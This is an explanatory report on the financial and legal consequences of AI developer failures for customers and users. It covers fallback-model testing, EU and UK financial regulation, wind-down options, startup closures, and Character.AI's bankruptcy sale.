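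1. Choose a fixed set of tasks that resembles the real work, including rare and difficult cases, and have staff agree on the right answers.
2. Run the set on the present model and record the accuracy.
3. Cut off the present supplier completely and run the same set on the fallback, using only files the customer holds itself.
4. Measure the fall in accuracy, the change in fees and the hours that staff need to correct the additional mistakes.
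5. Set the longest interruption the business can accept, and compare it with the time the switch took.

Cutting off the supplier during a test matters because many firms test only whether they can restore a system within one provider's facilities, which is easier. RegTech Analyst's *How DORA redefines ICT exit planning for financial firms* points out that this proves little about a forced move to another provider. In a forced move, the firm may lose access to the old system before the new one exists, and it has to check its security controls again at the new provider.

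In this invented example, an insurer uses a model to send 20,000 claims a month to its teams. Redirecting a claim that went to the wrong team takes 15 minutes of staff time at $40 an hour, and staff have 480 hours a month for this work. The current model costs 10 cents a claim, and the fallback model costs 6 cents. The insurer tests both on 500 past claims.

| Model | Claims sent to the right team | Claims to correct each month | Hours of rework | Rework and model fees |
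|---|---|---|---|---|
| Present model | 95% | 1,000 | 250 | $12,000 |
| Fallback with the old prompts | 87% | 2,600 | 650 | $27,200 |
| Fallback with rewritten prompts | 92% | 1,600 | 400 | $17,200 |

The fallback is 40% cheaper per claim but more expensive overall. With the old prompts it also needs more hours than the staff have. Rewriting the prompts solves that problem, although the margin is thinner than it looks, because the insurer tested only 500 claims. The 95% confidence interval for an accuracy p measured on n tasks is approximately:

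p ± 1.96 × √(p × (1 − p) / n)

A result of 92% on 500 claims has a margin of error of plus or minus 2.4 percentage points. At the bottom of that range, staff would need about 520 hours a month, which is more than they have. If the insurer tested 2,000 claims and again measured 92%, the margin would shrink to 1.2 points, and staff would need at most about 460 hours a month.

The drill also took too long. The insurer promises a first reply within five working days, and its teams need three of those days, so it can go at most two days without sorting. Rewriting the prompts took three days, so the insurer failed the drill. It can easily fix this by keeping the rewritten prompts, and it will pass if the next drill takes half a day.

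Even a two-day stop would create extra work for staff over the next ten working days. About 2,000 claims would be waiting when the fallback started, and correcting its mistakes on them would take 40 hours. The fallback's ordinary mistakes already take up 20 of the 24 staff hours available each day, which leaves only four for the backlog. Staff could not sort every claim by hand instead, because at six minutes a claim, that would take 2,000 hours a month.

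The insurer can also run the same test set on its current model every month to catch drops in accuracy that would otherwise go unnoticed. Shelby recommends that a firm decide in advance how low accuracy can fall before it treats the model as having failed. For this insurer, accuracy below 90.4% would require more than 480 hours of rework. Shelby acknowledges that a model used through a supplier's interface is harder to monitor than one the firm runs itself, because the supplier can change the model without notice.

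If the customer's product relies on the supplier's safeguards, the test set should include requests the model ought to refuse. A fallback model that sorts claims well might still give the public advice that the old model would have blocked.

### The rules for banks and insurers

Banks, insurers and other financial firms in the EU have to do much of this by law. The Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has applied since January 2025 and covers the technology they use, including AI. According to the text on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, a firm must have an exit strategy for every outside technology service that supports a critical or important function. The strategy must cover both the supplier's failure and a decline in the quality of the service. The firm must also test its exit plan, identify alternatives and work out how to move its data.

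DORA also requires every technology contract to provide for the return of the firm's data in an accessible format if the supplier becomes insolvent or stops operating. Contracts for critical functions must require the supplier to report anything that might seriously affect its ability to deliver. They must also require it to keep providing the service during a transition period, which has to be adequate for the complexity of the service, though DORA doesn't set a number of days. Before signing, the firm must consider which insolvency law would apply and what might prevent it from recovering its data quickly.

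These duties fall on the financial firm, which has to get its suppliers to accept them. In July 2026 the EU's financial supervisors published a statement on the risks of advanced AI models. The statement creates no new legal duties for AI developers, according to Mondaq's *Frontier AI And DORA*, but developers can expect banks to ask more about their security, resilience and subcontractors.

Failures at suppliers are common. EU financial firms reported 3,383 major technology incidents in 2025, and nearly 1,000 of them, about 29%, began with an outside provider, according to Mondaq's *ESAs Publish First Annual Report On Major ICT-related Incidents Under DORA*. Two-thirds of all the incidents caused little or no disruption. These figures cover technology suppliers of every kind, and they don't measure how well firms would cope if a supplier closed for good.

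UK rules require financial firms to identify their important services, set a limit on disruption to each, and stay within that limit in severe but plausible circumstances. Shelby argues that many firms don't apply these rules to AI, because the committee that approves a model and the team that plans for outages rarely share a list of what the firm uses.

The EU and the UK can also designate a supplier as critical to the whole financial system and oversee it directly. Neither has designated a specialist AI developer.

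| | EU | UK |
|---|---|---|
| Who designates | The three European financial supervisory authorities | The Treasury, usually on the regulators' recommendation |
| Designated by early December 2026 | 19 companies, including Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud and Microsoft | Nine companies: Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud, Microsoft, Oracle, BlackRock, Bloomberg, Bottomline, Broadridge and Form3 |
| Specialist AI developers among them | None | None |

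ESMA's *The European Supervisory Authorities designate critical ICT third-party providers* (2025) explains how the EU authorities chose the 19 companies. They collected firms' lists of technology contracts, then assessed how many important functions relied on each supplier and how easily firms could replace it. An AI developer could therefore qualify as banks come to rely on it more. CNA's *AI companies will likely come under EU financial supervision, regulators say* reported on December 2, 2026 that the official in charge of joint oversight under DORA expected AI companies to meet the criteria but gave no timetable.

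The UK's first four designations of critical third parties took effect in July 2026. In response, a parliamentary committee said the government might need to add specific AI firms (Mondaq, *UK Designates First Technology Providers Under The Critical Third Parties Regime*). The five companies added in November supply financial data, software and payment services (Wraight, 2026, *Treasury designates BlackRock, Bloomberg and three more firms as critical third parties*). The Treasury expects the total to remain small.

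Google develops its own AI models, and the three big cloud companies sell other developers' models, so regulators already oversee part of the supply chain. But UK oversight covers only the services that matter to the financial system. A bank that buys Claude from a designated cloud company can't assume that any regulator has examined Anthropic's finances.

Designation wouldn't keep a developer in business either. According to the UK government's *UK financial system strengthened with new safeguards for major technology providers*, regulators can collect information from designated companies, assess their resilience, and make and enforce rules for them. Financial firms remain responsible for the risks from their own suppliers. The FCA's *UK financial regulators to begin overseeing Critical Third Parties announced by Treasury* adds that designation is not the same as authorization, the approval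 a bank needs before it can operate.

Under DORA, the supervisor can fine a designated company that withholds information, obstructs an inspection or fails to report what it has done about recommendations. The fine can be up to 1% of the company's average daily worldwide revenue, charged each day for up to six months. For a company with OpenAI's 2025 revenue of $13.1 billion, that would be about $360,000 a day and $65 million in total. A healthy developer could easily pay that, but fining a nearly insolvent one would only hasten its failure.

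### The EU Data Act

Since September 12, 2025, the EU Data Act has given customers in every industry a right to switch cloud suppliers. A contract can require at most two months' notice, after which the supplier normally has 30 days to complete the move. During that time it has to help the customer and keep the service running. If 30 days is technically impossible, the supplier can take up to seven months but has to explain why. After the move, the customer has at least another 30 days to retrieve its data. A supplier can charge no more than its own costs for the switch, and from January 12, 2027 it can't charge for the switch at all. It can still impose a penalty for ending a fixed-term contract early.

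The Act applies to "data processing services", defined as on-demand access to a shared and adjustable pool of computing resources. The definition doesn't mention AI models, but it covers cloud software as well as rented computers, so a model that customers reach through an API probably qualifies. Customers of much cloud software have no control over the computers that run it, so the same lack of control probably doesn't exclude an AI model, though a developer could argue that its customers only buy answers. A system built mainly for one customer is exempt from some of the rules. In November 2025 the European Commission also proposed lighter rules for some older contracts, so customers that signed before the Act applied should check which rules apply to them.

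Even if the Act applies, the customer gets its data but not the model. It can take what it put in and what the service produced, but not the supplier's trade secrets. Prompts, uploaded documents and saved answers should be portable, but the weights of a fine-tuned model probably aren't, because they contain the supplier's own work as well as the results of training on the customer's data. Only suppliers of basic computing infrastructure have to help customers get comparable results from the new service. Other suppliers have to provide open interfaces and data in a common format, so the customer still has to test how well another model does the job.

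The switching rules also depend on the supplier being able to pay for its computers. If a contract requires the full two months' notice and the supplier has six weeks of cash left, the service may stop before the 30-day move begins.

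## Choosing between new money, a sale and an orderly closure

When the developer's board decides to act largely determines whether customers have time to move. A board with a year of cash left can try several ways of saving the company, but each one takes cash and goodwill, which a declining developer is using up.

The table lists the options in the order they usually become unavailable. The times are rough estimates, and a very large developer would need longer for most of the options.

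| Option | Who has to agree | How long it takes | Effect on users | Effect on safety staff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cut costs | The board | Weeks, or months where staff are owed notice | The service continues, but new models may come later | They are at risk at once |
| Renegotiate compute commitments | The cloud suppliers | Weeks to months | Little changes unless the developer gives up capacity it needs | Jobs are safer, but testers may get less computing time |
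| Raise money at a lower price | The board, new investors and often existing ones | Two to six months | The service continues | They stay if the new owners want them, but their shares lose value |
| Sell the company | The board, shareholders, the buyer and sometimes competition authorities | Three months to a year | The buyer may keep the service or only the technology | The buyer may merge them into its own team |
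| Make a hire-and-license deal | The board, the larger company and the staff it wants | Days to weeks | The service continues with far fewer people behind it | Researchers tend to leave, and the rest lose their help |
| Close in stages | The board and usually the shareholders | One to three months | Users have time to export their data and move | The developer needs them until the last day, and a few of them afterwards |

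Cost cuts come first because they work best early, as in the worked example of a developer losing customers. Suppliers will renegotiate while the developer can still offer something, such as part payment or future business. Investors and buyers need time to check the accounts, and a buyer who knows the cash is running out can wait for a lower price.

A hire-and-license deal may still be possible after attempts to raise new money or sell the company have failed, because the larger company wants the people more than the business. But it has to happen before those people leave on their own. A staged closure remains possible while the company has enough cash left to pay for it.

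### Stability AI's rescue

Stability AI, the London company behind the image generator Stable Diffusion, used several of these options at once. In October 2023 it had $4 million in the bank, according to AndroGuider's *Stability AI Lands a Lifeline from Sean Parker, Greycroft* (2024). It expected to make $11 million in sales that year and spend $99 million on cloud rent and $53 million on wages and other operating expenses. At that rate it was losing almost $12 million a month, so $4 million would last about ten days.

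Stability AI stayed in business for eight more months, partly on its suppliers' credit. Its founder and chief executive, Emad Mostaque, left in March 2024 under pressure from investors. One of them, the venture capital firm Lightspeed, had urged the company to sell itself, CCStartup reported. The company was still considering a sale in May, but on June 25 it announced a rescue instead, according to The Next Web's *Stable Diffusion to live on* (2024).

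Stability AI's new investors reportedly put in $80 million. They also persuaded cloud companies and other suppliers to forgive about $100 million of debt and cancel $300 million of future payments, according to Complete Music Update's *Stability AI raises new finance, appoints Sean Parker as Chair* (2024). These concessions were worth about five times as much as the new money, which would not have covered the existing debt without them.

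The suppliers probably had little to gain by refusing. A bankrupt Stability could have paid only a small part of what it owed, and AI chips were scarce in 2024, so a cloud company could rent the same machines to someone else. If chips were plentiful, a supplier would have more reason to hold a developer to its contract.

In the rescue, the existing owners lost control of a company that investors had valued at more than $1 billion in 2022. Some of its key researchers had also left. But it had no debt left by December 2024, according to Fortune (2024). In August 2026 Stability AI (2026) announced another $76 million from investors including Sony Music and Electronic Arts, which brought the total raised under the new management to $232 million. It now focuses on tools for musicians, film-makers and other creative professionals.

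### When a larger company hires the staff

Inflection AI, which made the chatbot Pi, had raised more than $1.5 billion. On March 19, 2024, Microsoft announced that it had hired two of Inflection's founders, Mustafa Suleyman and Karén Simonyan, and most of its 70 employees. Microsoft agreed to pay Inflection $650 million, according to Bloomberg's *Microsoft to Pay Inflection AI $650 Million After Hiring Staff* (2024). About $620 million was for a license to Inflection's models. The other $30 million was for Inflection to give up any legal claims over the hiring, according to South China Morning Post's *Microsoft to pay Inflection AI US$650 million after hiring most of staff*.

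A person familiar with the deal said that Inflection's investors would get their money back, according to Bloomberg's *Inflection AI Plans Pivot After Most Employees Go to Microsoft* (2024). Microsoft paid less than half of what they had invested, so the rest would have had to come from elsewhere, such as Inflection's unspent cash.

Pi's users first heard that nothing would change immediately. In May Inflection removed Pi from WhatsApp and Facebook Messenger, and in August it announced a limit on free messages, according to Neowin's *Inflection pivots from personal chatbot after Microsoft nabs founders*. The new chief executive, Sean White, told Axios he expected the limit to save a lot of computing without affecting many users (*Inflection caps its Pi chatbot amid enterprise pivot*, 2024). Techzine's *Remnant of Inflection AI restricts use of chatbot Pi* described Inflection as struggling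 to keep operating with almost no staff.

In *The Future of Pi*, White announced a tool to help users leave by exporting their conversations in a documented format, although Techzine pointed out that ChatGPT and Gemini could not yet import them. Pi has lasted longer than many predicted, and in July 2026 Inflection AI (2026) released an updated version with better voice and memory.

OpenAI's plan to buy Windsurf, which made an AI coding assistant, for about $3 billion lapsed on July 11, 2025. Google then paid about $2.4 billion to license Windsurf's technology and hire its chief executive, a co-founder and some of its researchers. Most of the roughly 250 employees stayed at Windsurf. On July 14 Cognition, another maker of AI coding tools, agreed to buy the rest of the company, including the product, brand and customer contracts. The service continued, but within a month Cognition had laid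 off about 30 of the staff and offered the others money to leave.

Talk of a sale had already hurt Windsurf's customers. In June, Anthropic cut off most of Windsurf's direct access to Claude because it did not want to supply a company that OpenAI was about to own.

The business that Google left behind had hundreds of corporate customers, which attracted a second buyer. Pi was free to use and expensive to run, so Inflection turned to business customers and gave Pi less computing power. Character.AI, whose founders Google hired in a similar deal in 2024, went bankrupt about two years later. Before agreeing to such a deal, a board should ask whether the remaining business can support itself and who will run it.

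A developer that sells a license to a larger company and lets it hire staff should also ask who will run the safeguards. The larger company chooses the staff it wants, usually the people who know how the models work. Those who stay may be able to answer abuse reports but not repair a broken filter. The developer could use part of the license fee to keep some engineers for this work, or require the larger company to lend it some for a year.

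These deals are faster than an ordinary purchase partly because the companies don't treat them as mergers, but regulators can disagree. In *Microsoft Corporation's hiring of certain former employees of Inflection*, the UK's competition authority decided in 2024 that the Inflection deal counted as a merger, but cleared it because it saw no realistic prospect of a substantial loss of competition.

### Builder.ai's sudden insolvency

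Sometimes a lender makes the choice before the board does. Builder.ai, a London company that sold an AI-assisted service for building apps, had raised more than $450 million from investors including Microsoft and Qatar's sovereign wealth fund. In 2025 its new management found that earlier sales figures had been far too high. Viola Credit, a lender, then took $37 million from the company's accounts, leaving about $5 million. On May 20 Builder.ai announced it was entering insolvency.

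Builder.ai had about $42 million just before its lender acted, which could have paid for a staged closure. If a company's lender can take its cash, the board should therefore plan around what would be left afterwards. The board also needs to talk to the lender before the company breaks the terms of the loan, while they may still be able to agree on a budget for closing.

### Five closures compared

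AI companies have not been closing unusually often. At SimpleClosure, a company that helps startups shut down, they made up 14.4% of closures in the first half of 2026, down from 17.7% two years earlier. The figures cover only that firm's clients, and the number of AI companies among them may still have risen, because its total closures grew a lot.

The next table compares the closures of five small companies, none of which ran a service that a hospital or bank was likely to depend on.

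| Service | Announced | What stopped, and when | Help with leaving | Refunds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moxie, a $799 talking robot for children | December 2024 | The online service, at first expected to end within days, ran until late January 2025 | Software for running the robot from a home computer | None for most customers |
| Humane's AI Pin, a $699 wearable assistant | February 18, 2025 | Calls, messages and AI answers, on February 28 | Ten days to download photos, videos and notes | Only for purchases in the previous 90 days |
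| Relay, which automated office tasks | July 16, 2026 | Free accounts on August 15, paid accounts on September 14 | Export tools, and 60 days of free service for paying customers | The unused part of annual plans |
| Ollie, a family assistant that worked by text message | By October 31, 2026 | Everything, on November 6 | Export instructions by text message | Unused months |
| Rocket, which built apps and websites from written descriptions | November 28, 2026 | Building features on December 6, everything else on December 31 | Downloads, copying of code to another site, and a support team | Unused time after December 5 |

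Relay treated its paying customers best. It stopped charging them on the day it announced the shutdown and gave them extra credits to run their old and new systems side by side, according to Inbox Zero's *Relay.app Is Shutting Down* (2026). Inbox Zero, which sells a competing product, warned that customers would still have to rebuild their automated tasks because other tools could not import Relay's files directly. People Matters' *Relay shuts down operations; CEO Jacob Bank joins Google* reported that Relay's founder and some of its staff moved to Google's Chrome team.

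Ollie had raised $7.5 million but could not grow fast enough to raise more, according to *AI Assistant Shutdown Closes Ollie's $7.5M Family App* (Chen, 2026). Its users had at most a little over a week's notice. They had not depended on it for long, however, since the app launched only in June 2026 (Forristal, *The AI graveyard*).

Rocket gave 33 days' notice, but paid features were available only for the first week. Websites that customers had built and hosted on Rocket will go offline on December 31, so those customers need a new host as well as a new tool. Rocket had been trying to raise $40 million to $50 million. Mint cites a report that accountants checking Rocket's books found annual recurring revenue in the single-digit millions, although Rocket had told investors it was about $60 million. Rocket disputes this and blames the failed round on its chief executive's sudden heart illness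 in late September, when the company had only a few months of cash left.

Whichever account is right, Rocket's owners decided to close it while it could still pay its debts. They appointed an outside agency to check the debts, preserve the records and liquidate the company. Any money left over will go to the employees. That gives them a reason to stay and help customers leave, although nobody yet knows how much there will be. Rocket had raised $25.2 million in all, according to Realtid's *Lovable-konkurrent lägger ned*.

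Embodied, which made the Moxie robot, had counted on an investment that fell through at the last minute, according to Popular Science's *‘I love you… goodbye’*. Parents had to explain to children aged five to ten why the robot would soon stop talking to them. After an outcry, Embodied and some of its former engineers prepared OpenMoxie, a program that performs some of the company's server functions on a home computer. Owners had to install an update on the robot before the servers closed, as AppleInsider reported, so a family that missed the news could lose the chance to use OpenMoxie. Most customers would get no refund, according to HackSignal's *Moxie Robot Maker Races to Open Source Platform Before Shutdown*.

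OpenMoxie came with no technical support and no security guarantee, according to Robots-Blog's *OpenMoxie Release*. Parents became responsible for a system that holds open-ended conversations with young children. For a family with some technical skill, this was probably better than a robot that no longer worked, but it left the safety work to people who had never done it.

Humane had more money to work with. It discontinued the AI Pin as part of a deal with HP, which paid $116 million for Humane's software and more than 300 patents and hired many of its staff, according to MacRumors' *Humane's $700 Ai Pin Discontinued and Defunct After Less Than 1 Year* (2025). The Decoder reported that after February 28 the device could do little more than show its battery level.

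Consumer Reports' *Should Humane's Asset Sale Orphan an IoT Device?* (2025) estimated that refunding everyone who bought Humane's AI Pin would have cost at most about $5.6 million, less than 5% of what HP paid in the sale. A company that buys another outright normally takes on its duties to customers, but HP bought only selected assets, which let it argue that it owed the pin's owners nothing. US law makes exceptions, for instance when an asset sale is effectively a merger, and Consumer Reports thought some of these might apply. Even when a sale raises enough money for refunds, customers may not get any of it. They are safer if the sale agreement sets aside money for refunds and a few months of service.

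### When to stop looking for money

Embodied might have survived if the investment had arrived, and boards in this position are often tempted to wait a little longer. Suppose a developer has $24 million, loses $6 million a month, and would need $15 million for a two-month closure, including refunds and final pay. The board can look for money for another six weeks and still afford to close properly. If it waits three months and finds nothing, it will have $6 million left, less than half of what it needs.

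Now take a customer who would spend $50,000 moving to another supplier with two months' notice, but would lose $200,000 if the service stopped overnight. If the board waits the full three months with a 25% chance of success, the customer's expected loss is:

0.75 × $200,000 = $150,000

That is three times the cost of a planned closure. Waiting would be better for this customer only if the chance of success were above 75% and the new money saved the company for good.

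The owners see it differently. If the developer closes today, they might share the $9 million left after closing costs. After six weeks that money is gone and they have nothing left to lose, so even a 5% chance of rescue appeals to them. It therefore makes sense for the board to set the last date for a funded closure early, while the owners still have something at stake. Investors who promise money after that date should have to pay some of it in advance.

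Stability AI's survival is a good argument against applying such a rule too strictly. By the rough calculation above, it was ten days from running out of cash, yet it is still in business three years later. But many of its users had downloaded its models and could have kept running them without the company, so a sudden stop would have hurt its staff and suppliers more than those users. Users of a children's robot or an assistant with access to a family's calendar bear much more of the risk, so the board of a company offering such a product should stop earlier.

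A harder objection is that announcing a closure early can itself start a run. An investor who was close to agreeing may also withdraw. US law normally requires employers with at least 100 staff to give 60 days' notice before closing a site, but they can give less if they were seeking money at the time and reasonably believed that giving notice would have stopped them from getting it.

The objection to announcing a closure is strong when the company only *might* close, but weaker once the board has decided to close and has the money to do it. Relay had already stopped charging its customers, so it lost no revenue when some left early, and it probably saved some computing. Staff may stay for a bonus paid on the last day. Suppliers will still worry, so the board should pay for the final months of computing, or agree on the terms, before it tells anyone else.

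The board has to keep its discussions private for a while, which is unfair to anyone who becomes a customer in the meantime. A developer can reduce the harm by ending sales of annual plans and finishing its export tools once closure is a serious possibility. It also needs an announcement ready in case the news leaks. Reports of trouble with Rocket's accounts, for example, appeared on November 18, ten days before customers received any dates.

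### Selling the code and the staff's old messages

A closing company can sell its code and internal records. Keelan Miskell, who was shutting down a cryptocurrency startup, received about $25,000 for its code and was waiting for roughly $15,000 more for its staff's work documents and messages, according to VirasoroVirtual's *Las startups que cierran venden sus datos a laboratorios de IA* (2026). SimpleClosure, which arranged the sale, opened a marketplace for such material in April 2026 and has handled more than 150 deals. Nearly half of the closures it manages now include a sale of code or data.

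Buyers of workplace message archives include AI developers and companies that build simulated offices where AI agents learn tasks such as fixing software or drafting legal documents. Real messages record how colleagues disagree and make difficult decisions, which is hard to invent convincingly. Nobody has published a test of how much training on real archives improves agents, and offers for the same archive vary widely.

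Companies that sold their internal data typically received between $10,000 and $100,000, according to Jacobs in *Slack chats and internal data from failed startups*, which cites Forbes. For a developer losing $10 million a month, even the higher figure would cover only about seven hours of losses. Larger archives can be worth far more. Google paid $10 million for decades of data from the bankrupt Spirit Airlines, including 100 million emails.

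The employees who wrote the messages may not have expected strangers to read them. SimpleClosure removes personal details before a sale, but Marc Rotenberg, founder of the Center for AI and Digital Policy, told Forbes that the material still concerns "identifiable people". A chat about a colleague's illness can identify them even without a name.

SimpleClosure's terms require the seller to declare that it has the necessary rights and has obtained any consent the law requires from staff, customers and suppliers, according to Arab48's *بعد إغلاقها* (2026). This protects the broker better than the people whose information is in the files, because if the declaration is false, the company that made it may no longer exist.

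Customers' data has somewhat stronger protection in the United States. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, has warned that it may be unfair or deceptive for a company to collect data and then quietly change its privacy policy so that it can share the data or train AI on it. When the electronics chain RadioShack went bankrupt in 2015, the FTC recommended that any buyer of its customer records follow the original privacy policy and ask customers before using the records in a materially different way. This was advice in one case and doesn't bind later sellers. In the EU, a buyer that relies on its "legitimate interest" in using personal data must show that it needs the data and that its interest outweighs the rights of the people concerned.

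An AI developer's most valuable archive may be its users' conversations, which can be far more private than office messages. Ollie had promised never to sell its users' data or train models on it. Relay told customers it would permanently delete their accounts and data on the closing date. A developer that makes the same promise should delete the data before it starts selling its other assets, because a board with unpaid staff will find it hard to delete something a buyer has just offered to pay for.

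## What bankruptcy does to the service, the staff and the users: Character.AI

Character.AI held chats from more than 21 million US accounts when it filed for Chapter 11 on October 12, 2026. Its founders had left for Google and most of its staff were moving to Disney, but the app stayed online. In early December, a buyer agreed to keep running it. A company in Chapter 11 has to put its contracts, bids and reasons before a court, so outsiders can follow this case much more closely than the private closures of Relay or Rocket.

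### How a popular app ran out of money

Two Google researchers, Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas, founded Character.AI in November 2021 and launched its chatbots in September 2022, two months before ChatGPT. In spring 2023 the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz invested $150 million at a valuation of more than $1 billion. In August 2024 Google paid $2.7 billion for a non-exclusive license to the technology and hired back the founders and some of their researchers. Character.AI then stopped developing new models, according to CzechCrunch's *Dá se přežít, když vás 2x vysají obři?* (2026).

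The employees took over ownership of the company, which now had about 70 people. PYMNTS's *Character.AI Explores Sale or New Funding Amid Rising Costs* reported that in 2025 the company's executives talked to possible buyers, and to investors about raising a few hundred million dollars. The talks produced neither a sale nor new funding. Lawsuits and investigations had scared off buyers and investors, according to court papers described in *Disney наняла сотрудников Character.AI и хочет получить её технологии* (2026).

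Megan Garcia brought the best-known suit after her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III, became attached to one of the chatbots and died by suicide in 2024. Other families also sued. In late 2025 Character.AI barred users under 18 from open-ended chats and started showing advertisements. In January 2026 Character.AI and Google agreed to settle five cases.

States continued to sue and investigate Character.AI. Kentucky sued in January 2026, the first state to do so over an AI chatbot, according to Bloomberg Government's *Kentucky Lawsuit Offers Blueprint for States to Sue AI Chatbots* (2026). Pennsylvania sued in May over a chatbot that had allegedly posed as a psychiatrist and given a fake license number, CBS News' *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes* (2026) reports. Investigators for New York's attorney general used accounts registered to children aged 12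 to 15 and counted 669 harmful interactions in 50 hours, according to Ryan's *Character.AI Could Sell Millions of Private Chats* (2026). Character.AI disputed the attorney general's account of its safety practices and pointed to its age checks, content filters and mental health resources.

The chief executive, Colin Adams, told the court in a sworn declaration that 46 states and territories were investigating the company. KQED's *Your Chatbot Just Went Bankrupt. What Happens Now to Your User Data?* (2026) reports that Adams blamed the bankruptcy on high legal costs, the struggle to become profitable and investors' fear of litigation. The company was losing $8 million to $9 million a month. According to its court papers, it has about 12 million monthly users, who spend an average of two hours a day on the app. News reports often use an older figure of more than 20 million, which was roughly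 the peak.

Character.AI was losing only about 70 cents per month for each of its 12 million users. It might have covered the loss with somewhat more advertising or a few more subscribers if investors had given it time. But nobody could tell investors what the remaining lawsuits would cost, and a new investor's money might have gone to plaintiffs.

### The filing and the first bills

The automatic stay, which begins with the filing, stops private plaintiffs as well as creditors from pursuing the company. A family that had not settled would have to bring its claim to the bankruptcy court in Delaware, alongside unpaid suppliers. Under an exception for governments, a state can continue a suit to enforce its consumer protection laws, but it can't collect a money judgment outside the bankruptcy. Kentucky and Pennsylvania could therefore still try to change what the chatbots did.

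Managers normally stay on in a Chapter 11 bankruptcy, but a trustee replaces them in Chapter 7, which is for liquidation, according to a comparison by the American Bankruptcy Institute. A Chapter 7 trustee needs the court's permission to operate the business and is unlikely to know how to run a chatbot or its filters. The choice of chapter may therefore determine whether users still have access to an AI service the day after the filing.

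If a company in Chapter 11 can't pay its new bills from its income, the court can attract a loan by letting a new lender be repaid before existing creditors. Disney had already paid Character.AI $5.5 million, with another $12.5 million due if Disney won the auction. (The $18 million total is slightly less than the $20 million price in most reports.) At the earlier rate of loss, $5.5 million would last about 20 days.

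Moving staff to Disney probably saved more. Disney expects to pay the 66 people it hired about $60 million a year, or $5 million a month. If Character.AI had been paying them close to that in cash, their departure cut its monthly loss by more than half, unless Disney charges for lending them back. Without that saving, Character.AI would have lost $21 million to $24 million in the 80 days from the filing to the planned completion of the sale, almost as much as the cash a buyer offered for the platform.

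A supplier may refuse to continue until its old bills are paid. Paying them is unfair to the other suppliers, so a court will allow it only with evidence that the supplier is critical, meaning that the business can't replace it and that it would otherwise stop. In 2004 a federal appeals court in Chicago ruled against the retailer Kmart, which had paid about $300 million of old debts to 2,330 favored suppliers without showing that they would have stopped deliveries.

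A cloud company with a long contract often fails this test, because the contract obliges it to continue as long as the developer pays for new use. It can still expect to be paid what it was already owed if the developer wants to keep the contract for the long term. A small firm that reviews abuse reports on a month-to-month contract has a better case for early payment, since it is free to leave. A developer that cares about its safeguards should include such firms on the list it gives the judge in the first days, which tends to focus on the companies that keep the servers running.

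Employees have priority for up to $17,150 each in unpaid wages earned in the 180 days before the filing. Consumers who paid in advance for a personal service have a lower priority, for up to $3,800, which would cover almost any chatbot subscription. Both groups are paid before ordinary creditors, if any money is left. Character.AI said in *An Update on Character.ai* (2026) that subscriptions and billing were unchanged and that it intended to warn subscribers before changing paid features.

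### Contracts the company can keep or drop

Section 365 of the bankruptcy code lets the debtor, the company in bankruptcy, keep or reject most contracts that both sides are still carrying out. To keep a contract, the debtor must pay what it owes under it and show that it can perform in future. It can usually transfer that contract to a buyer, even if the contract forbids this. Rejecting a contract counts as a breach, so the other side gets a claim for damages, which ranks alongside the claims of other unsecured creditors.

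Rejecting a contract in bankruptcy gives an AI developer a powerful way out of a compute commitment. Suppose the developer still has to pay $200 million for computers that the supplier could rent to someone else for $140 million. If the developer rejects the contract, the supplier has a claim for the $60 million difference. If creditors recover 20 cents on the dollar, the supplier gets $12 million. But the developer can't keep the cheap part of a contract and reject the expensive part, and it needs another source of computing before it rejects the contract.

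Licenses that the developer holds from others are harder to keep. If it has a non-exclusive license to somebody else's patent or copyrighted software, the owner can usually stop it from passing the license to a buyer. Courts in Delaware may not even let the developer keep the license without the owner's consent. A buyer of an AI service should therefore find out which parts of the system the company owns. *Bankruptcy Issues Raised by Generative AI* (2026), a guide from the law firm Morgan Lewis, says that the value of AI assets at auction depends on which of them the company owns and what a buyer can do with them.

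When the bankrupt developer granted the license, its customer is at risk. In 1985 an appeals court let a bankrupt company reject a license and so take back technology that its customer was using. Congress responded in 1988 with section 365(n), which lets the licensee either treat the license as over and claim damages, or keep its rights to the intellectual property as they stood just before the bankruptcy filing. A licensee that keeps its rights must go on paying royalties, can't deduct its losses from them, and can't make the bankrupt company provide updates, repairs or support.

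This works well for a licensee that already has a copy, so Google could probably keep using the technology it licensed in 2024 whatever happened to Character.AI. In the 2014 case of the bakery chain Crumbs, a New Jersey bankruptcy court ruled that even a sale of the company's assets doesn't end a licensee's rights unless the licensee agrees. Licensees would still be wise to object to a sale order that doesn't mention their rights.

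Most customers of an AI developer have no copy of the model. They send requests to the developer's machines and receive answers, which looks more like buying a service than licensing intellectual property. A customer could point to the words "license to access and use" in its contract, and a court might agree that section 365(n) applies. Even then, the customer would gain little, because the section preserves its right to use the model but the law excuses the developer from running the servers after the contract is rejected.

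It would also have a claim for damages. If a business paid $10,000 a month for a model with a year left on the contract, and a replacement costs $14,000 a month, its claim is $48,000. If creditors are paid 20 cents on the dollar, it receives $9,600. A customer with weights in escrow is better placed, because section 365(n) also covers the escrow agreement.

### The opening bids and the auction

Section 363 of the Bankruptcy Code lets companies sell their assets long before they agree with creditors on a final plan. The buyer takes the assets "free and clear" of the old debts and claims, and creditors have claims on the sale money instead. In its *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026), the company says it wants to sell substantially all of its assets this way.

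An opening bidder, known as a stalking horse, agrees to a price before the auction, which sets the minimum. It may get a fee if someone outbids it. Character.AI had two stalking horses because Disney wanted only a license to some of the company's technology, and the company needed another bidder for the app.

| Date in 2026 | Step | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| September 18 | Preparation | Disney and Character.AI sign an agreement on help with running the service |
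| October 12 | Filing | The automatic stay begins and the app stays online |
| October 13 | First opening bid | Disney offers $20 million for a license |
| November 4 | Rules for the auction | Judge Brendan Shannon approves them over the states' objections |
| November 14 | Second opening bid | Character.AI chooses Smirks and Pangs Acquisition LLC, which offers $10 million in cash for the platform |
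| November 18 | Privacy | The US Trustee, the Justice Department's bankruptcy watchdog, names a privacy ombudsman |
| December 1 | Auction | Smirks and Pangs wins the platform and Disney the license |
| December 7 and 8 | Sale hearing | The judge considers whether to approve the sales |
| About December 31 | Completion | The buyers pay and take over, if the judge approves |

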